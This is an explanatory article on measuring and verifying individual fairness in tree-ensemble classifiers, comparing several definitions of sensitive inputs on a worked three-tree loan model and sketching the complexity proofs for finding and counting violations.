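# Counting the inputs on which a tree-based model's decision depends on a protected attribute

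## Background: tree models, protected attributes and two ideas of fairness

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Given a list of facts about a loan applicant, for example, it returns approval or refusal. Many lenders and insurers use classifiers built from decision trees, which they train on records of past cases. Those records often include protected attributes (some papers call them "sensitive features"), such as race, sex or age, on which the decision should not depend. A trained model may approve one applicant and refuse another who differs only in a protected attribute. Computer scientists have built tools that look for such pairs in tree-based models, or prove that none exist. Since late 2025, two research groups have measured how much of the space of possible inputs is affected.

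### How a tree ensemble reaches a decision

A decision tree is a flow chart of comparisons. Evaluation starts at the top node, called the root. Each internal node compares one feature of the input with a fixed number, called the threshold, for example by testing whether income is below 300. The result determines which of two branches to follow, and the comparisons continue until the path ends at a leaf. The leaf holds a number, which is the tree's output. Every input reaches exactly one leaf.

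A single small tree is easy to read but usually too crude to predict well, so practitioners combine many of them into a tree ensemble. Every tree in the ensemble processes the same input, and the model adds up the leaf values. The sum is the raw score:

s(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + Tₘ(x)

Here x is the input and T₁ to Tₘ are the trees. The most common training method, gradient boosting, adds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its best-known implementations are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, note that XGBoost performs remarkably well with 100 trees of depth five or six. A model of that size makes up to 600 comparisons for each applicant, too many for a person to follow by eye.

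The raw score can be any real number, so a boosted classifier converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when s is 0. The model gives the favourable decision when σ(s) exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the raw score is positive. The model's confidence is the probability of the predicted class, which is the larger of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s). A raw score of 3 means approval with a confidence of about 0.95, and a raw score of −3 means refusal with the same confidence.

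Random forests, the other common kind of tree ensemble, train their trees separately. In the original version, the trees vote on the class. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the popular scikit-learn library averages the trees' outputs instead, and an average is a sum divided by a constant. Methods for analysing sums of trees therefore also apply to forests that average.

### A loan model with three trees

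Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, illustrate their method on a boosted model small enough to evaluate by hand. It predicts eligibility for a loan from three features:

- income, a real number from 0 to 1000
- race, a code from 0 to 4
- age, a whole number from 0 to 100

Race is the protected attribute. Zhao and colleagues don't specify a currency for the incomes or name the groups that the race codes represent. The trees compare race codes with thresholds as if the codes were quantities, so "race below 2" means code 0 or code 1. The three trees have nine leaves in total.

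| Tree | Income | Race code | Age | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 300 | 0 or 1 | any | −0.17 |
| 1 | 300 or more | 0 or 1 | any | 0.85 |
| 1 | any | 2, 3 or 4 | any | −0.02 |
| 2 | below 600 | 0, 1 or 2 | any | 0.70 |
| 2 | below 600 | 3 or 4 | any | 1.62 |
| 2 | 600 or more | any | below 50 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 600 or more | any | 50 or more | 1.75 |
| 3 | any | any | below 50 | 0.72 |
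| 3 | any | any | 50 or more | −1.30 |

(One constraint in the paper's appendix leaves an income of exactly 1000 out of the second row. The paper's worked example includes it, so the omission looks like a slip.)

Suppose an applicant has an income of 500, race code 1 and an age of 40, written (500, 1, 40). In tree 1, the race code is below 2 and the income is at least 300, so the leaf value is 0.85. In tree 2, the income is below 600 and the race code is below 3, so the leaf value is 0.70. In tree 3, the age is below 50, so the leaf value is 0.72. The raw score is 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.72 = 2.27. The sigmoid converts this to a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^(−2.27)), or about 0.91, and the model approves the loan.

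If the race code changes to 2 and everything else stays the same, tree 1 contributes −0.02 instead of 0.85, and the raw score drops to 1.40. With code 3 or 4, tree 1 also contributes −0.02, but tree 2 now contributes 1.62, and the raw score is 2.32. Changing the race code therefore changes this applicant's score but not the decision, although it does change the decision for some other applicants.

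The arithmetic also shows why reading the trees one at a time is not enough. Changing this applicant's race code from 1 to 3 lowers the output of tree 1 by 0.87 and raises the output of tree 2 by 0.92. Either tree alone suggests a large effect of race, but the sum rises by only 0.05. In a model with 100 trees, effects like these can cancel for one applicant and add up for another.

### Why tree ensembles are common in decisions about people

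Organisations mostly keep data about people in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each feature. These tables mix numbers with categories, have missing values, and are often small by the standards of modern machine learning. Tree ensembles handle all of this well. *TabTune* (2025), a paper on a software library for tabular models, calls boosted trees the de facto standard for tabular prediction in research and production, and attributes this to their robustness and simplicity.

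Gradient boosting is also common in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported AI uses. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, came second with 10%. Many of the reported uses concern fraud detection or internal processes, not decisions about individual customers, and the firms rated 62% of all uses as having low materiality. But high-materiality uses were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking, where the data are often about people.

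Tree models no longer dominate when judged only on accuracy. For *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,030 tabular datasets and used them to test boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. They compared the best result from each family on the 1,815 datasets small enough for the version of TabPFN they used. Trees won on 31.6% of these datasets, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a newer version, so these shares may have changed.

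Trees still have the advantage in speed and tolerance of messy data. Jiang and colleagues found them significantly faster than neural networks, and strongest on datasets with skewed features. Trees compare each value with a threshold, which depends only on the order of the values, so a few very large incomes do not distort a split at 300.

### Individual fairness and group fairness

Researchers have proposed many competing definitions of fairness for classifiers. Most are definitions of either individual fairness, which compares one person with another, or group fairness, which compares rates between groups.

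Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its standard form: a classifier should treat people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task at hand. To make this exact, they assume a metric d, a function that gives the distance between any two people for that task. They also let the classifier be random, so that it assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the outcomes. The requirement, known as a Lipschitz condition, is that for every pair of people x and y

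D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures the distance between two distributions. With two outcomes and the simplest choice of D, the condition limits the gap between two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance, the other must have at least 70%.

This definition depends on the metric. Dwork and colleagues envisage that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would supply it and that it would be open to public debate. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) lists this as a practical weakness, and also notes that the definition compares only people who are similar.

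Verification research usually uses a stricter and simpler version of individual fairness. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) limits how far two people can differ in each feature and still count as similar. The strict version sets this limit to zero for ordinary features and removes it for protected ones, so any two valid inputs that differ only in protected attributes must receive the same decision. Two inputs that break this rule form a sensitive pair, and each is a sensitive input.

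The strict form avoids the need to agree on a metric, but it is much narrower. A model that doesn't use race as an input satisfies it automatically, even if the model relies on a proxy for race, such as a postcode that tracks it closely. The original framework can address proxies, at least in principle, because a suitable metric can treat two applicants as similar even when they live in different districts. The strict form can't do this because it compares only applicants with the same postcode.

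Group fairness compares the rates of favourable decisions across groups in a population. Demographic parity, which Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity, requires that the same share of each group receive the favourable decision. Equalized odds requires these shares to be equal among people with the same true outcome, for example among those who would repay a loan and, separately, among those who would default.

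A classifier can satisfy either kind of fairness and violate the other. Dwork and colleagues show that a classifier can satisfy demographic parity and still be blatantly unfair to individuals. For example, a lender could approve equal shares of two groups but deliberately pick the wrong applicants from one of them, perhaps to make that group look like a bad risk. They also prove that their Lipschitz condition guarantees parity between two groups only when the groups are close under the metric, which roughly means that their members can be matched in pairs of similar people. If one group has much lower incomes and income is relevant to the task, treating similar people similarly will leave a gap in approval rates.

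John and colleagues describe individual fairness as a worst-case notion and group fairness as an average-case one. A single bad pair violates individual fairness, however rare it is. A rare pair hardly affects group measures, because they average over many people.

### Testing and formal verification

Testing tools look for sensitive pairs by generating inputs, changing the protected attribute and comparing the decisions. The early tool Themis generates its inputs at random. Its successor Aequitas also starts at random, then concentrates on inputs close to those where it has already found discrimination. Every pair that such a tool reports is a real violation, but the tools can miss pairs, and John and colleagues stress that none of them can guarantee the absence of bias.

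Formal verification is meant to provide that guarantee. A verifier uses the model's internal structure to try to prove a statement about all inputs at once. It is sound if, whenever it reports no sensitive pairs, the model has none. It is complete if it always finishes with either that report or a genuine pair. John and colleagues note that sound and complete methods exist for tree ensembles, among other models, but that their worst-case running time grows exponentially.

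The structure of trees makes it possible to prove a property for infinitely many applicants. The loan model compares income with only two thresholds, 300 and 600. Incomes of 301 and 599 therefore lead to the same leaves, and whatever holds for one holds for every income in between. This makes verification a finite problem, though often a very large one.

Much of the earlier work on verifying machine learning addressed a narrower task, local robustness, which asks whether the decision stays the same when one given input changes slightly. That task allows a search around a single point. A fairness proof has to cover the whole input space, including inputs that describe no realistic applicant, such as an age of 3 with an income of 900, which the loan model accepts.

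### Three questions about one model

An auditor can put three different questions to a model such as the loan classifier:

- Does a sensitive pair exist?
- How many inputs are sensitive?
- Do groups of real people fare differently?

Ahmad and colleagues study whether a tree ensemble has any sensitive pair. The answer is either a proof that none exists or one concrete example. A proof shows that the model meets the strict form of individual fairness. An example is much less informative because violations are so common. Zhao and colleagues observe that most of the models researchers use as benchmarks in this field are unfair in this sense. If two candidate models both have a sensitive pair, a developer still cannot tell which is worse. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, make the same objection to tools that stop at a single pair, and argue for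 counting instead.

Counting distinguishes a model that goes wrong in a small, remote part of its input space from one that goes wrong almost everywhere. It is also harder than finding a single input where the model goes wrong. Naik and colleagues compare this to logic, where programs that look for one solution to a formula routinely handle millions of variables, while programs that count all the solutions manage far fewer. Counting requires only the model and the permitted range of each feature, not data about actual people.

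The question about groups does need such data. A group audit statistically compares decisions or errors between groups, using a list of people with their features and group membership. To check equalized odds, the auditor must also know how each case turned out. The result depends on the people in the list as well as on the model. Two lenders could use the same loan model and get different group audit results because their applicants differ, while the number of sensitive inputs would be the same for both.

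## What exactly is counted

Before counting sensitive inputs, an auditor has to decide which changes matter and what to compare the total with. Researchers have made these decisions differently, and their definitions can give very different results for the same model. For the loan model with race protected, 30% of inputs are sensitive under one definition, but there are no sensitive pairs under another that has a modest confidence requirement.

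### Sensitive inputs and the fairness score

*FairQuant* (2024), a paper on neural networks, applies the strict form of individual fairness to one input at a time. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGemini*, had already turned this idea into a percentage, also for neural networks. They allow several protected attributes and require at least one of them to change. Let X be the set of all permitted inputs and S the set of protected attributes. The set U of sensitive inputs is then

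U = { x ∈ X : some x′ ∈ X has x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i ∉ S, x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ for some j ∈ S, and f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

and the measure, which they call the fairness score, is

fairness score = 1 − |U| / |X|

The sensitive share is |U| / |X|, where X is the set of possible inputs and U is the set of inputs for which changing the protected attributes can alter the decision. The bars denote size, which is length or volume for real-valued features and the number of values for whole-number ones. If a model has 1,000 possible inputs and 200 of them are in U, its sensitive share is 20% and its fairness score is the remaining 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a bank could require a fairness score above 95% from a model that approves credit.

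The loan model is small enough to calculate this by hand. Its trees split race at 2 and 3, so codes 0 and 1 always get the same score, and so do codes 3 and 4. Adding up the leaf values gives every score the model can produce:

| Age | Income | Race code 0 or 1 | Race code 2 | Race code 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 50 | below 300 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| below 50 | 300 to below 600 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
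| below 50 | 600 or more | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 50 or more | below 300 | −0.77 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 50 or more | 300 to below 600 | 0.25 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 50 or more | 600 or more | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

A positive score means approval. The sign changes along a row only for applicants aged 50 or over with an income below 600. Among them, the model approves only codes 3 and 4 when income is below 300, and refuses only code 2 when income is between 300 and 600. Incomes below 600 make up 0.6 of the income range, and 51 of the 101 possible ages are 50 or more. The sensitive share is therefore 0.6 × 51/101, or 30.3%, and the fairness score is 69.7%.

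The race codes don't appear in that calculation. If any two codes in the same row lead to different decisions, every code in that row has a partner with the opposite decision, so all five are sensitive. The sensitive share measures how often race can decide the outcome, not how many people are disadvantaged by it, so it includes applicants who benefit. For a 60-year-old with an income of 400, the model approves four of the five race codes, and all five inputs count. Overall, the model approves 60% of its sensitive inputs.

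Counting pairs of inputs that differ only in race gives a different number from counting inputs, because it reflects how evenly the decision splits the race codes, not only whether it splits them. The five race codes form ten pairs for each combination of income and age. For applicants aged 50 or over, six of the ten pairs have different decisions when income is below 300, and four do when it is between 300 and 600. Over the whole input space, 15.1% of pairs are sensitive, which is half the share of inputs that are sensitive.

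### Adding a tolerance and a confidence threshold

The basic definition compares only inputs that are identical outside the protected attributes. It never compares two applicants whose incomes differ by one unit, which seems too strict if the aim is to treat similar people similarly. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) lets each ordinary feature differ by up to a tolerance εᵢ. For categories, the distance is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't, and the tolerance is 0.5, so ordinary categories must still match.

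A tolerance creates a problem wherever the decision depends on a continuous feature. If a model approves incomes above some level and refuses those below it, two applicants on either side of that level can be arbitrarily close and still get different decisions. Only a model that gives everyone the same decision avoids such pairs entirely. Athavale and colleagues therefore add a confidence threshold κ. A pair violates their property only if the decisions differ and the model's confidence in at least one of them is above κ. They assume that a well-behaved network has low confidence near a decision boundary, so they treat a confident prediction right next to an opposite one as a fault.

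Violations can remain even at a high threshold. On a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that is used to predict reoffending, Athavale and colleagues found a violating pair with different ethnicities at a threshold of 0.99. They proved that no such pair existed at 0.999.

Zhao and colleagues carried this property over to tree ensembles and made it quantitative. Their denominator is no longer the whole input space but the inputs that pass the confidence threshold:

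X_κ = { x ∈ X : conf(x) > κ }

U_ε,κ = { x ∈ X_κ : some x′ ∈ X has |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for all i ∉ S, x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ for some j ∈ S, and f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

fairness measure = 1 − |U_ε,κ| / |X_κ|

Here f(x) is the decision and conf(x) is the model's confidence in it. With κ = 0.5 and no tolerance, this is the fairness score of Xie and colleagues, except for inputs with a score of exactly 0.

With no tolerance and a threshold of 0.7, the loan model has no sensitive inputs. A confidence of 0.7 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.85 in either direction, and the largest score in the two sensitive rows is only 0.77 in either direction, a confidence of 0.68. The fairness measure is therefore a perfect 1, even though race can still decide the outcome for 30.3% of inputs. Zhao and colleagues justify the threshold by noting that organisations often exclude low-confidence outputs from decisions. That works if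 a person reviews the uncertain cases, but if the lender always follows the model's decision, the threshold leaves the applicants for whom race matters out of the count.

The change of denominator also has an odd effect at lower thresholds:

| Confidence threshold | Sensitive inputs above it, as a share of all inputs | All inputs above it | Sensitive share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 100% | 30.3% |
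| 0.60 | 12.1% | 81.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.64 | 12.1% | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 45.7% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 leaves the sensitive inputs the same but removes many non-sensitive inputs from the denominator, so the model looks less fair. An auditor who reports this ratio should also give the size of X_κ, because a stricter threshold can raise or lower the ratio.

Even a small tolerance can make the count include pairs whose decisions differ for reasons other than the protected attribute. In an example in their appendix, Zhao and colleagues set the tolerance to 5 for both income and age. Without a confidence threshold, this raises the loan model's sensitive share from 30.3% to 33.2%. One of the newly counted inputs is a 48-year-old with an income of 200 and race code 0, whose score is 1.25. The partner is a 51-year-old with the same income and race code 1, whose score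 is −0.77. The model treats race codes 0 and 1 identically, so age alone caused the change, and the pair is counted only because the codes differ.

The confidence threshold, meant to filter out pairs like this one, is less suited to trees than to neural networks because a tree ensemble's score jumps at each split point on a feature instead of passing smoothly through 0. Just below age 50, this applicant's approval has a confidence of 0.78, so it passes a confidence threshold of 0.7. With the same tolerance of 5, the sensitive share at that threshold is 6.1%, not zero. To attribute the changes to race, an auditor would have to set the tolerance to zero or check each pair separately. Zhao and colleagues test both no tolerance and a tolerance of 10% of each feature's range, and require ordinary categories to match in both cases.

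### When both predictions must be confident

Ahmad and colleagues ask for confidence on both sides of the change. They write F for the set of protected attributes and call a model (p, F)-sensitive if two inputs x and x′ that agree on everything outside F satisfy

σ(s(x)) ≥ 0.5 + p and σ(s(x′)) ≤ 0.5 − p

In raw scores, this means s(x) ≥ δ and s(x′) ≤ −δ, where δ = ln((0.5 + p)/(0.5 − p)). The paper illustrates the reason for this margin with a model that recommends television shows. Changing one feature moves the model's raw score from −1.1 to 0.7, while changing another moves it from 10.1 to −9.9. Both changes reverse the recommendation, but the second turns a nearly certain yes into a nearly certain no, which could do more harm. With p = 0.2, δ is 0.85 and only the second pair qualifies. The paper's experiments use p = 0.15, which gives a δ of 0.62, so both pairs would qualify.

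On the loan model, the two ways of applying confidence lead to opposite conclusions. Requiring a confidence of 0.6 on one side leaves 12.1% of all inputs sensitive (see the table above). Requiring it on both sides (p = 0.1) leaves none, because every approval in the sensitive rows has a score of 0.30 or less, which is a confidence of at most 0.574. The model is therefore (p, F)-sensitive only for p up to about 0.074. Suppose the model refuses a 60-year-old with an income of 200 and race code 0 with a confidence of 0.68, but would approve the same person under code 3 with a confidence of 0.57. This is a violation under the one-sided rule but not under the two-sided rule.

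Under Ahmad and colleagues' definition, a model is either sensitive or not, but the parameter p gives some measure of degree. The largest p for which a model is sensitive describes its worst pair, but not how many inputs have such a pair.

### Counting cells with a score gap

Naik and colleagues count cells instead of measuring volume, and look at changes in the raw score instead of the decision. A cell is one combination of intervals between neighbouring thresholds, with one interval per feature. All inputs in a cell give the same result in every comparison the trees can make, so they get the same score.

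The paper represents each cell as a string of bits, with one bit for each threshold in the ensemble. A bit is 1 if the feature is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The loan model needs five bits, for income below 300, income below 600, race below 2, race below 3 and age below 50. The applicant (500, 1, 40) becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Some strings are impossible because, for example, an income below 300 is also below 600. A feature with m thresholds has m + 1 valid patterns, one for each interval, so the loan model has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells, although five bits can form 32 strings.

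The cell count C(S, d, G) is the number of cells b for which there is another cell b′ such that:

- b and b′ have the same bits for every feature outside S
- b and b′ differ in at most d bits
- |s(b) − s(b′)| > G

G is the score gap, and d limits the total number of thresholds the protected attributes may cross. Naik and colleagues give a small example in which two trees divide two features into nine cells. With d = 1 and G = 80, only two cells count. They are each other's partner, and their scores are −15 and 70.

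In the loan model, the score gaps between race codes depend only on income. Moving from one age group to the other shifts every race code's score by the same amount.

| Income | Codes 0–1 against code 2 | Code 2 against codes 3–4 | Codes 0–1 against codes 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 300 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 300 to below 600 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 600 or more | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |

With a score gap of 0.9 and race free to change (here, d = 2), all three cells count when income is below 300. Between 300 and 600, only the cells for code 2 and for codes 3 and 4 count. Each age group therefore has five cells that count, for a total of 10. If race may cross only one threshold, codes 0 and 1 can no longer be compared with codes 3 and 4. That comparison was the only one that made the low-income cell for codes 0 and 1 count, so each age group loses one cell and the total falls to 8.

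The decision changes in 6 cells, all for applicants aged 50 or over. The score gap picks up 5 of them, along with 5 cells of younger applicants whom the model approves whatever their race. It misses the cell for codes 0 and 1 with an income between 300 and 600, where changing the code to 2 lowers the score from 0.25 to −0.62. That change turns an approval into a refusal, but the gap of 0.87 is too small to be counted.

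A score gap is useful if the lender uses the score itself, perhaps to set an interest rate. It can mislead if the lender uses only the decision, because its effect depends on where it occurs. A rise from −1 to 1 takes the probability of approval from 0.27 to 0.73 and reverses the decision, while an equal rise from 3 to 5 takes it only from 0.95 to 0.99. The chosen gap also has to suit the size of the leaf values. Naik and colleagues used a gap of 2 for eight of their ten datasets and 0.05 for the other two, where the leaf values were so small that a gap of 2 would have left nothing to count.

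Side by side, the four definitions differ as follows:

| Measure | What must change | Form of the result | How far the protected attribute may move | Loan model, race protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness score | decision | share of all inputs | to any permitted value | 69.7%, so 30.3% sensitive |
| Fairness measure with tolerance and confidence | decision, with one prediction above κ | share of inputs above κ | to any permitted value | 85.2% at κ = 0.6 with no tolerance, so 14.8% sensitive |
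| (p, F)-sensitivity | decision, with both predictions confident | yes or no | to any permitted value | yes for p up to 0.074 |
| Cell count | raw score, by more than G | number of cells | across at most d thresholds | 10 cells for G = 0.9 and d = 2 |

An auditor could mix these choices, for example by counting the cells with a changed decision or measuring the volume of the cells with a large score gap. For a gap of 0.9 and any change of race, the 10 cells are 56% of all cells but contain 48% of inputs. The percentages differ because a cell for code 2 covers one race code while the others cover two.

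The range of each feature affects the shares but not the cell count. If the permitted incomes ran from 0 to 3,000 instead of 0 to 1,000, the loan model's sensitive share would fall from 30.3% to 10.1% without any change to the trees, and the number of sensitive cells would still be 6. None of the four definitions accounts for how common each input is among real applicants. Whether to do so is a separate choice.

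### How the protected attribute affects the count

The more values a protected attribute can take, the more likely it is that one of them changes the decision. If the loan model permitted only race codes 0 to 2, applicants with incomes below 300 would no longer be sensitive, because the model refuses everyone with these codes in the older group and approves everyone with them in the younger one. The sensitive share would halve to 15.1%. With only codes 0 and 1, it would be zero. An applicant's age can change to any of 100 other values, while a two-valued sex feature can change to only one, so a larger sensitive share for age doesn't by itself mean that the model relies more on age than on sex.

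Adding a threshold on the protected attribute can also raise the cell count without changing any decision. When any change to the attribute is allowed and the decision must change, either all the cells in a row are sensitive or none are. The loan model has two sensitive rows with three race intervals each, which gives 6 sensitive cells. Suppose another tree splits race at 1 but adds too little to the score to change any decision. Each row then has four race intervals, so the count rises to 8 out of 24 cells, while the sensitive share stays at 30.3%.

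A limit on the number of thresholds crossed is easiest to interpret for an ordered feature such as age, where it can restrict the comparison to people of similar ages. The restriction is only rough, because thresholds are unevenly spaced. The loan model has one age threshold, so a change from 49 to 50 and a change from 0 to 100 both count as a distance of one. Naik and colleagues describe a model trained on diabetes data that splits one feature at 0.005, 0.009 and 0.073. A change of just over 0.004 can cross two of these thresholds, while the much larger change from 0.01 to 0.07 crosses none.

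For race, the distance has no such meaning. Code 2 lies between codes 1 and 3 only because someone numbered the groups that way. Suppose the lender renumbers them and adjusts the trees so that every person gets the same score as before. The count can still change. With a score gap of 0.9 and d = 1, the original order gives 8 cells. Placing old codes 0 and 1 between old code 2 and old codes 3 and 4 gives 4, and placing old codes 3 and 4 in the middle gives 10. If race may change freely, the count is 10 under every numbering, so there is little reason to limit the distance for an attribute whose values have no natural order.

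Many developers give each category its own yes-or-no feature instead of a number. Changing from one race to another then switches one feature off and another on, which changes two bits if the model splits on both features. A limit of d = 1 excludes that change but still permits changes that produce inputs with two races or none. For this encoding, the counter needs an extra rule that exactly one of the features is on, and d must be at least 2.

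Auditors can protect several attributes at once, and the combined share of sensitive inputs can exceed the sum of the separate shares. In the loan model, protecting race alone makes 30.3% of inputs sensitive, and protecting age alone makes 24% sensitive. Protecting both makes 60% sensitive, because changing race, age or both can reverse the decision for every applicant with an income below 600. For example, a 40-year-old with an income of 200 and race code 3 is approved and would still be approved if only race or only age changed, but would be refused with race code 0 and age 60.

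The definitions treat such combinations differently. Xie and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues require at least one protected attribute to change. As written, the definition of Athavale and colleagues requires all of them to change, so if race and sex are both protected, it would not compare a man with a woman of the same race. Naik and colleagues combine every interval of one protected attribute with every interval of the others, but they limit the total number of thresholds crossed to d. With d = 1, two attributes can never cross thresholds together, so the count misses joint effects like the one above.

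If no tree splits on the protected attribute, changing it has no effect on the score. The attribute has only one interval, and without a tolerance the count is zero under every definition. Zhao and colleagues report a fairness measure of 1.0000 and no sensitive inputs for race and sex in a model trained on US census data, and for sex in a model trained on data about law students. They don't report whether the trees split on those attributes. The trees may use them but never strongly enough to change a decision, in which case a count based on a small score gap would be positive. With a tolerance, the count can be positive even for a model that doesn't use race, as the example of the 48-year-old and the 51-year-old shows.

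### Comparing the cell counts of two models

A cell count depends on where a model splits its features, even when a split changes no decision. Suppose a developer gives the loan model a fourth tree, which splits income at 100 and has leaf values of 0 and 0.01. No decision changes, because every existing score is at least 0.25 away from 0. But the new split divides the low-income row for older applicants in two, and the number of cells where race changes the decision goes from 6 of 18 to 9 of 24. Both the count and the proportion rise, though the model's fairness has not changed.

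Naik and colleagues deal with this when comparing models trained with different complexity penalties by combining the thresholds from all four models in each comparison and counting every model on the combined set. If the three-tree loan model also uses the threshold at 100, it has 9 sensitive cells out of 24, the same as the four-tree version. With a score gap and a limit on distance, the auditor must also keep G and d the same. Even then, extra thresholds on the protected attribute make a given d more restrictive, since the same change may cross more of them.

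Using shared thresholds makes the models' counts comparable, but the ranking can still depend on which other models are in the comparison. For example, suppose a second lender's model has the same five thresholds as the original loan model, but race changes its decision only for applicants aged 50 or over with incomes of 600 or more. This model has 3 sensitive cells and the loan model has 6. If the auditor adds a third model that splits income at 700 and 800, the second lender's count rises to 9 while the loan model's stays at 6. The sensitive shares don't change, remaining 20.2% for the second lender's model and 30.3% for the loan model.

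## Finding one sensitive pair, or proving there is none

A tool that only has to determine whether a sensitive pair exists can ignore volumes and cell counts, but it must still account for every possible input. Verifiers for tree ensembles do this by working with cells, or with larger pieces called boxes, instead of individual inputs.

### Cells and boxes

A solver can describe cells as the cell count does, with one true-or-false bit per threshold, but it also needs a rule that excludes the impossible bit strings. If a feature has thresholds θ₁ < θ₂ < … < θₘ, and bit bⱼ means that the value is below θⱼ, the rule is

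b₁ ⇒ b₂ ⇒ … ⇒ bₘ

The loan model has only 18 cells, but a model with ten features and 20 thresholds on each has 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, which is too many for a verifier to list.

Boxes are coarser. To construct one, pick a leaf in each tree and combine all the conditions on the paths to those leaves. The loan model's trees have three, four and two leaves, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. Half of them contradict themselves. For example, the first leaf of tree 1 requires an income below 300, and the last leaf of tree 2 requires an income of 600 or more. The other 12 combinations are the model's boxes. Each row of this table describes two of them, one per age group:

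| Race code | Income | Cells per box | Score, age below 50 | Score, age 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | below 300 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.77 |
| 0 or 1 | 300 to below 600 | 1 | 2.27 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1 | 600 or more | 1 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 2 | below 600 | 2 | 1.40 | −0.62 |
| 3 or 4 | below 600 | 2 | 2.32 | 0.30 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 600 or more | 2 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Boxes never overlap, because an input reaches only one leaf in each tree. Together they cover all 18 cells.

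Once a verifier has the boxes, it can easily find a sensitive pair by looking for two boxes whose decisions differ and whose ranges overlap on every unprotected feature. The loan model refuses two boxes and approves ten, so there are 20 combinations to check, and three of them contain a sensitive pair. One combines the refused box for codes 0 and 1 with incomes below 300 and the approved box for codes 3 and 4 with incomes below 600. These boxes overlap for incomes below 300, so a 60-year-old with an income of 200 gets a different decision under code 0 than under code 3.

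This check is enough to verify a single tree. The leaves are the boxes, and a tree of depth six has at most 64 of them, which form at most 2,016 pairs. An ensemble of 100 such trees has up to 64¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, a 181-digit number. Most of these combinations are contradictory, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of trees.

### Why the search is hard in the worst case

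Ahmad and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a sensitive pair is NP-hard, even with one protected attribute and trees of depth 3. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so a fast method that works for every ensemble is unlikely to exist.

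Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3CNF-SAT, which is known to be NP-hard, into a tree ensemble. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, and the task is to set the variables to true or false so that every clause holds. Take this small example with two clauses:

(v₁ or v₂ or v₃) and (not v₁ or not v₂ or v₃)

The construction has three steps:

1. Add a new variable, v₄, and a third clause that holds only when v₄ is true.
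2. Turn each clause into a tree that tests its variables one after another. If any alternative holds, the tree's output is 1/3. If all three fail, it is −1.
3. Make v₄ the protected attribute.

When all three clauses hold, the raw score is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. When at least one fails, the score is at most 1/3 + 1/3 − 1 = −1/3. The model therefore approves exactly the inputs that satisfy every clause. For a puzzle with m clauses, each positive leaf is 1/(m + 1), and the score is either 1 or at most −1/(m + 1).

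If some setting of v₁ to v₃ solves the original puzzle, the model approves that setting when v₄ is true and refuses it when v₄ is false, so the two inputs form a sensitive pair. If the puzzle has no solution, the model refuses every input and no sensitive pair exists. A fast method for finding sensitive pairs would therefore also solve 3CNF-SAT quickly. Without the extra clause, a puzzle that every setting solves would give a model that approves every input, so there would be no sensitive pair even though the puzzle has solutions.

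Ahmad and colleagues use this construction only for the existence question, but it also shows that counting is hard. Each solution of the original puzzle gives exactly two sensitive inputs, one with v₄ true and one with v₄ false. A setting that isn't a solution gives none, since the model refuses it either way. The example has six solutions among its eight settings, so 12 of the model's 16 inputs are sensitive. Halving the number of sensitive inputs therefore gives the number of solutions. Counting the solutions of such puzzles is a standard #P-hard problem, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Counting sensitive inputs is therefore also #P-hard.

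Counting can be hard even when finding a pair is easy. If each clause has only two alternatives, a computer can quickly find a solution or show that there is none, but counting the solutions remains #P-hard. The same construction turns these puzzles into ensembles of depth 2, for which finding a pair is also easy but counting is hard.

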